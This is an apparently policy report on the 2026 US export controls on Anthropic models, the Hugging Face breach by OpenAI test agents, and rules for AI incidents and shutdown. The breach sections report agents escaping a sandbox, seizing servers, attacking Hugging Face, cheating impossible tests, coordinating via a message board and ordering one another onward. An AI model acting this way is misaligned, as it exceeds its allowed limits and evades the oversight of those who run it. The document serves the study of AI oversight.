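The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. It can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

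The June letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether in Paris or in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic had no licence and no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If it had kept the models running for Americans, it would have broken the rule whenever a foreign national logged in. Americans therefore lost access too, although the letter did not forbid them to use the models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the practical effect a "global kill switch".

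Lawyers have doubted from the start that export law authorizes these controls. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, since the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military uses it meant to prevent. The other provision the letter cited allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This fits better, but it leaves open whether using a model counts as an export.

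The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that letting a customer query a model probably doesn't release its technology under the export rules. The customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS has held that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release of the technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that a rival laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own system on the answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. But the export rules exclude ordinary compiled software from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work back from it to the original code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled software a release, it is hard to see why the possibility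 of copying a model through its answers should make answering questions one.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, because the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That would justify controlling dangerous answers. A ban on every answer to every foreigner would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones, a factual question on which the two sides disagreed. He also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote access. Its members evidently thought existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

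The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little time to consider the case.

BIS also issued the letter quickly and without review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, confirmed the lack of review to a House committee in July and said the law did not require one. A normal licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter needs no sign-off from them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Democrats on the committee objected to making policy by private letter, and that a Republican also asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely.

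Foreign governments had particular reason to worry. On 5 June Trump had signed a memorandum demanding that no supplier be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later his administration made an American supplier cut off allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warning of becoming "a nation that can be unplugged overnight." The White House defended the decision as balancing innovation and national security, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*.

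### What the government kept

The controls lasted 18 days, much less than the CDC's border order, and Lutnick lifted them completely. In return, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and The Indian Express (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for future models too. Anthropic's own list also includes early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research.

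OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners after the White House asked it to. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI said this should not become the "long-term default". In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path set out in the June order.

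If an official can say that about a framework, it is not very voluntary. The order of 2 June had disclaimed mandatory licensing only for its section on testing, and the export letter relied on a different law. One person told Axios in June that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". In Kreuder-Sonnen's terms, this is roughly a formal rollback that works as a ratchet in practice, because the licence requirement is gone but developers have to assume that another could arrive at any time.

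On 10 June, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, and he wanted the government to be able to block a release that the tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous. Anthropic therefore did not oppose such a power, but it objected that this decision followed no transparent process set out in law. Some of its critics thought it had brought the trouble on itself by talking so much about the dangers of AI, but even if they are right, that would not justify regulating by secret letter.

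Another possible explanation was retaliation. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls when they were imposed. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, and the warnings from several companies suggest that officials had a real concern to act on. The government could have dispelled much of the suspicion by publishing its reasons for the controls.

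### Who decided

Lutnick signed the letters, so the decision was formally his. Accounts of how it was reached come mostly from unnamed sources and differ on how much he mattered. Transformer attributes the decision to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, and describes Lutnick as less influential than they were. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives him a larger part and says the episode restored his standing.

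Bessent's role is the most surprising, because the Treasury does not oversee AI testing. He had worried early about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and companies trusted him. Wiles, who usually stayed out of AI policy, listened to Bessent and helped reopen talks with Anthropic. Cairncross, whose job covers cybersecurity, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council argued for terms friendlier to industry, much as Sacks had done.

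Politico also lists Kessler, the White House staff secretary, a deputy chief of staff and a policy assistant among those who took part in the first discussions. It does not list Chris Fall, then the head of CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models had been offline for three days.

Transformer writes that Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But CAISI's evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision. Such caution is warranted because nobody outside the government has seen the evaluations or knows what they recommended.

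Kessler gave Congress a different account. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said the assessment function was elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. This is the only on-the-record account from a responsible official, but Kessler did not say that CAISI had found Fable 5 too dangerous to stay on the market. His answer about CAISI would be true even if nobody had asked the office whether to shut down a model.

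CAISI probably had more say over how the controls ended. If the official who spoke to Axios is right, researchers at CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes, and the models returned only after various agency heads had approved later ones. In that case, CAISI's role resembled that of AFSSA, the French food agency that changed its mind before France ended its beef ban, except that AFSSA published its opinions. But the source, as a government official, had reason to make an improvised decision sound methodical.

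### The institute in 2026

President Biden had the Commerce Department create CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying then that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. A year later, he took a model off the market on national security grounds.

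No law defines CAISI's duties, and no company has to submit to its tests or act on the results. In that respect it is weaker than EFSA, whose opinions the Commission must take into account.

The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the post after four days. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic, although the government gave no detailed explanation. Fall replaced him and resigned in August. An official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. By 8 November it had not done so, and Arvind Raman, who took over NIST only at the end of June, was running both NIST and the institute.

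Burns's removal made political sense because the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. But most of the people who understand frontier models work at the companies that build them, so an institute that tests those models will find most of its qualified candidates there. A government can manage the resulting conflicts of interest by requiring disclosure and limiting which evaluations a person may work on. If it instead excludes anyone who worked for an out-of-favour company, it loses expertise and makes the next director careful about whom to offend.

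The public could then see less of CAISI's work. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, CAISI stopped publishing assessments. According to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the halt, which was to last while the administration carried out the executive order. CAISI could continue testing and share its results inside the government. The order's 60 days for designing the testing framework ended at the start of August. That month, weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, members of Congress began asking why CAISI was not publishing. It had still not resumed in November.

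CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer estimates that CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, counting half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute has six to eight times as much money, depending on whether one counts the loan, and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. That may partly reflect the American secrecy, but CAISI must also find fewer vulnerabilities because its staff is smaller.

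On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the change as the start of a new era. By mid-October CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Closer to the president

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report, attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months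 earlier to help manage the institute. If so, the White House helped run CAISI from about April, well before Fable 5 appeared, and Cairncross's part in the publication halt is easier to understand.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report of 8 November, describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages, but neither has official confirmation.

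Supporters of the move say that closeness to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June are their best evidence, because CAISI had the testers but people with access to the president made the decision. An institute inside a standards agency inside the Commerce Department will hear about such a decision late. Supporters can also cite Britain, where the AI institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute appears to have more influence across government than CAISI does.

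Critics worry that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. CAISSI never had much legal independence, because it belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president. It did have some distance from them, a professional staff and the ability to publish, but one of its prospective supervisors has reportedly already helped to take away its ability to publish.

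The worst part of the arrangement, as the Associated Press describes it, is its informality. A court or a committee of Congress can ask to see a minister's formal instruction overruling a technical body, but a request in a meeting to soften a finding may leave no record. CDC employees rarely reported political interference even when they believed they had witnessed it, and CAISI has fewer staff and no permanent director to protect them.

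The institute's closeness to the White House would be much less troubling if it could publish its findings. The British institute's findings appear under its own name in the companies' reports, so the public could see if a prime minister ignored them. CAISSI's advice may carry more weight from inside the White House, but outsiders could not tell whether officials had followed it, ignored it or never asked for it. Kessler has already defended one decision before Congress by citing an assessment that nobody outside the government could read.

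## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and its aftermath: who investigated and who acted

In June 2026 the US government shut down two AI models over a weakness that had caused no disclosed harm. The next month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost control of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time OpenAI itself decided what to stop, when to restart and what outsiders could examine.

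### The attack and the missed alarms

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools, with little human supervision. OpenAI measures how well its agents can hack by giving them exercises in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. It switches off some safeguards during these tests to see the models' full abilities. Most of the agents in the July breach ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Many of the exercises, which came from the ExploitGym set, were impossible to solve as intended, so the agents looked for ways to cheat.

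OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, one of the company's teams saw in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal server, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July.

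The agents were back on the internet a day later. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI still did not know its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

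Another alarm went off inside OpenAI on 19 July. By then, agents had also taken control of one of its research clusters. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that it was the attacker (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

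Hugging Face therefore warned the public five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July server failure did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Communication failed similarly at Fukushima, where nobody told the prime minister's aides about TEPCO's video link. But OpenAI's explanation is weaker for 27 June, when responders had already connected the alarm to agents using a message board and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing warning signs and failing to act on them, which seems fair. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it learned that it was responsible, and told the public the next day.

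### Who paused the training, and for how long

OpenAI describes every step of the containment as its own decision. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and cut most of the research environment's internet connections. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work on the family of experimental models involved, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. According to its first public statement, it also regularly briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026).

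The pause in training extended beyond the models that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, had probably taught the experimental model some of its bad habits. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

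OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the breach and because of Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in it. On 7 August the company said that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous models. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had reportedly given Anthropic 90 minutes' notice before taking its models away.

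OpenAI also judged for itself whether Astra was safe to release. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from a new test modelled on the breach, which placed tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed, ran and interpreted the test itself. Its own investigation had also found that agents reason about how their tests work, so a model might behave well because it recognises a test that resembles the breach.

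There is a decent case for self-regulation here. OpenAI accepted an expensive pause without waiting for an order, and it changed how staff respond to alarms. Under the new rules, if a monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the default had been to let the test run unless the staff on call had a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored work. However, OpenAI adopted these costly rules after an embarrassing incident and could drop them when a competitor catches up, and no outside body could hold it to them.

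### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each released a report on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control when they may not follow their developers' wishes.

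Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement had described them as trying to steal the test's solutions. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check. Better protection of the answers would not have removed this motive.

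The access was substantial by industry standards. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. They also received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They estimate that they received slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

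OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, listed in Redwood Research's copy of the report, about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. None addresses why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The outside investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents had done, but they could not examine the human decisions that are normally central to an accident inquiry.

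The investigators could not run the experimental model either. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it by then. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to review the enormous transcripts. Wijk and colleagues admit that these agents made errors and cannot rule out that some were deliberately misleading.

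METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say that no redaction affected their main conclusions except where they noted it. They also disclose that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their editing. They stand by their findings, and their candour makes the report more credible, but it is awkward for investigators to need the goodwill of the company they are investigating for their next investigation.

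METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs more access than investigators had at OpenAI, where they could interview staff and read most of the transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's conditions: investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour.

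A comment on the forum LessWrong, under a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wants a law to require it for severe incidents if companies won't grant it. The NTSB can demand evidence and publishes its own conclusions, but it can only recommend changes, so a similar body for AI would not have to be a regulator. The criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI had no duty to invite anyone and let investigators in eight days after its first announcement, but it is a good argument against relying on invitations.

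### Whether a government could have compelled the evidence

The American institute, CAISI, could not have demanded any of this material, because no law requires companies to cooperate with it. It had been preparing for AI incidents in general. On 14 May, two days after an OpenAI agent left its first note for other agents, two federal officials presented Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space". They cited the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response procedures. By July, there was still no public body responsible for investigating a developer's runaway agents.

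Other parts of the federal government can compel evidence. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and prosecutors can seek search warrants, although American computer-crime law depends heavily on intent and no person told these agents to attack Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the breach did not prompt it.

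The FTC could probably have obtained much of what METR saw, and perhaps internal messages about the decision of 27 June, but it would have taken longer. It usually investigates whether a company treated customers or competitors unfairly, and it is not set up to work out why a model learned to cooperate with copies of itself. CAISI had people who could study that question but no right to the data. A joint investigation might have worked, with the FTC demanding the evidence and CAISI's researchers interpreting it, but someone would have had to arrange it during an emergency.

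### Britain's institute: findings without orders

The UK AI Security Institute fared better than CAISI in the summer of 2026, mostly because it could publish. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber testing. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Ranking the two companies' models would require knowing how often the institute tested each one. Still, the findings make it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face breach as one company's bad luck, especially since Anthropic and Meta had separately reported agents escaping from their own tests.

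The institute is much better funded than CAISI, but it too cannot make a company submit a model, delay a release or stop a test. Its influence comes from its expertise and connections. Transformer reports that the institute contributes to British regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. These links help its warnings reach people with legal powers, which CAISI's warnings apparently failed to do in June.

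OpenAI treated the institute's work as authoritative. In its statement of 21 July, it cited the institute's evaluation as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complicated attacks, and said the breach suggested these abilities applied in the real world. But measuring a model's abilities well could not prevent a breach caused by weak containment inside OpenAI. To prevent that, the institute would have needed to see how the company ran its own tests, and a British body has little leverage over an experiment in an American company's research environment.

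### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force. The Associated Press said it would in effect have the industry police itself (carried in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

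An external auditor could improve on the August investigation if it had regular access without needing a new invitation each time. It would still rely on a contract with the company it audits, and a company that broke its promises would face embarrassment but no penalty. The Accord leaves the power to order measures with whoever held it in July.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders he named were Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. He named nobody from the institute that tests the models. The leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

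The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. If the period began with the announcement, it ends at the start of February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, which tells members to review how the government currently learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen its response "under existing authorities". The review is sensible, because the government depended on companies to come forward that summer. But the government had no clear power in July to order a developer to stop a dangerous experiment, and existing authorities still don't include one, so the charter seems to rule out recommending it.

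The Force's purpose may also limit how thoroughly it investigates. Trump wants it to keep the United States in the lead, and Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Japan separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion after Fukushima because of a similar conflict, though the comparison is limited because the Force has no licensing powers. Ferguson's position is more delicate, because his agency is investigating some of the companies whose success the Force is supposed to secure.

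### The incident practices of October

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued the government's most detailed response to the problem, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, worked on them as part of NIST. The practices use the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI.

According to the National Law Review, they define an SI control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on a task or its means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system itself.

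An action does not count as uninstructed if the operator or an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 would therefore fall outside the definition, because it concerned people getting round a model's safeguards. The Hugging Face breach fits well, since no person told the agents to attack. However, the agents gave each other orders. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The words "one or more" allow us to say that the whole group acted without instruction, which is a better reading than a narrow one that might count the second agent as an adversarial source.

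Several of the practices address mistakes made that summer. Companies should automatically shut down the agents involved in an incident and pause similar ones, which would have settled the question on 27 June. Before restarting, they should confirm that their stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should also have people verify the main facts, and check those facts with models from outside the family that caused the incident. Wijk and colleagues, who worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, did not have this check by outside models.

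The company's own leadership still decides whether to restart, and should restart only when it is satisfied with the risk. Companies should notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised and make any reports the law already requires. The agencies also ask them to share incidents and near-misses voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Near-misses are the most useful to share, because hearing about the events of May and June might have warned other developers. But companies have the least reason to volunteer them, since nobody outside would otherwise find out.

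Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer has behaved reasonably, even though the agencies say they are not legal guidance. Courts and insurers could then give the practices some force. The institute's advice would matter much as EFSA's cereulide figure did, which became hard to ignore once it was public. This would take time, and a court would usually consider the practices only after somebody had been harmed.

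### Where authority moved

No public body held the powers that OpenAI used in July. Its decisions about its own models needed no new authority, unlike the WHO's travel warnings in 2003. The breach changed the arrangements around the company much more than the company's control over its models. METR and Redwood Research gained practical authority over the review because they wrote the most detailed independent account of what the agents did, but they could lose that authority as soon as a developer declined to invite them.

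Within the government, authority moved away from the technical institute. CAISSI kept part of the work on incident practices, but it now has to share incident reports with the NSA, and by November its officials were reportedly answering informally to a White House office. The Super Intelligence Force brought the subject even closer to the president. These changes give the president's office more control over what the government does, but they leave almost every decision about a runaway agent to its developer. The June export controls showed that an administration can suddenly find a legal tool when it wants one. The administration did not use one in July, perhaps because OpenAI was cooperating and had already stopped the models involved.

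Congress may become a stronger reviewer in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections and that their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committee chairs will be able to subpoena the records that METR had to request, and Senator Ed Markey has promised a large number of subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

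More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress. A caucus has no subpoena power of its own, so like METR it will depend on what companies choose to tell it. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. That power would not have covered the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to deploy it.

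## Who would decide in the next incident: laws in force, pending bills and a worked scenario

In early December 2026, no American law expressly let a federal official shut down a runaway AI model. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still writing their own rules because Congress had passed no comprehensive law. Two bills in the House of Representatives would create a shutdown power, and a third would have the NSA review models before release. Elsewhere, the European Commission can already take a model off the market, Britain depends on companies' cooperation, and China would rely mainly on its rules for cyber emergencies.

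### The law in force

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the strongest of these powers. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

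A voluntary code of practice turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines for the companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Meta refused to sign, so it has only the general duty to report without undue delay.

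The Commission also selects a scientific panel of independent specialists, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Like EFSA, the panel can raise concerns without being asked, but it cannot order anything. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model. Under Article 93 it can "request" that the developer reduce the risk, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

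Article 93 was not written for fast emergencies. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although the Commission can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. A recall has no expiry date, and the developer can challenge it in the EU's courts, but doing so does not automatically suspend it. The AI Office both assesses the model and prepares the decision to recall it, two jobs that EU food law keeps separate.

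California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports but gives nobody the power to stop a model. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation from the largest developers.

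SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law gives no AI institute a role. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents from January 2027.

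Britain has no equivalent law, and its AI Security Institute can't compel anyone to report an incident. In a national emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting water, energy or health services. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use this power even during COVID-19. It might let them cut off an AI service inside Britain, but it would not apply to a data centre in Texas.

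China has the shortest deadlines, and they apply to the organisations whose networks are affected. Under rules in force since November 2025, an operator of critical infrastructure must report a fairly serious cyber incident to its supervising authority and the police within one hour. For the most serious incidents, that authority then has half an hour to alert the national cyberspace regulator and the public security ministry. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial regulator. Operators must also write a summary report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

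These are cybersecurity rules, but China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, also covers risks from AI. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service offered to the public in China if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked. China's counterpart to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies with no power to give orders.

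### A shutdown order from Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would require companies to build and maintain the means to shut down their models, and to shut them down themselves when ordered to.

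The bill covers an AI system if training it used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the secretary of homeland security.

The bill covers four kinds of incident: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The last category is broad because it includes a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and the bill sets no minimum harm for it. On a literal reading, an office assistant that deletes a customer's files to finish a task sooner might qualify.

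After an incident, the secretary, acting through CISA's director, could order the company to stop the model, cut off users or take a milder step. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users what to expect as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which CISA would then check. The company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

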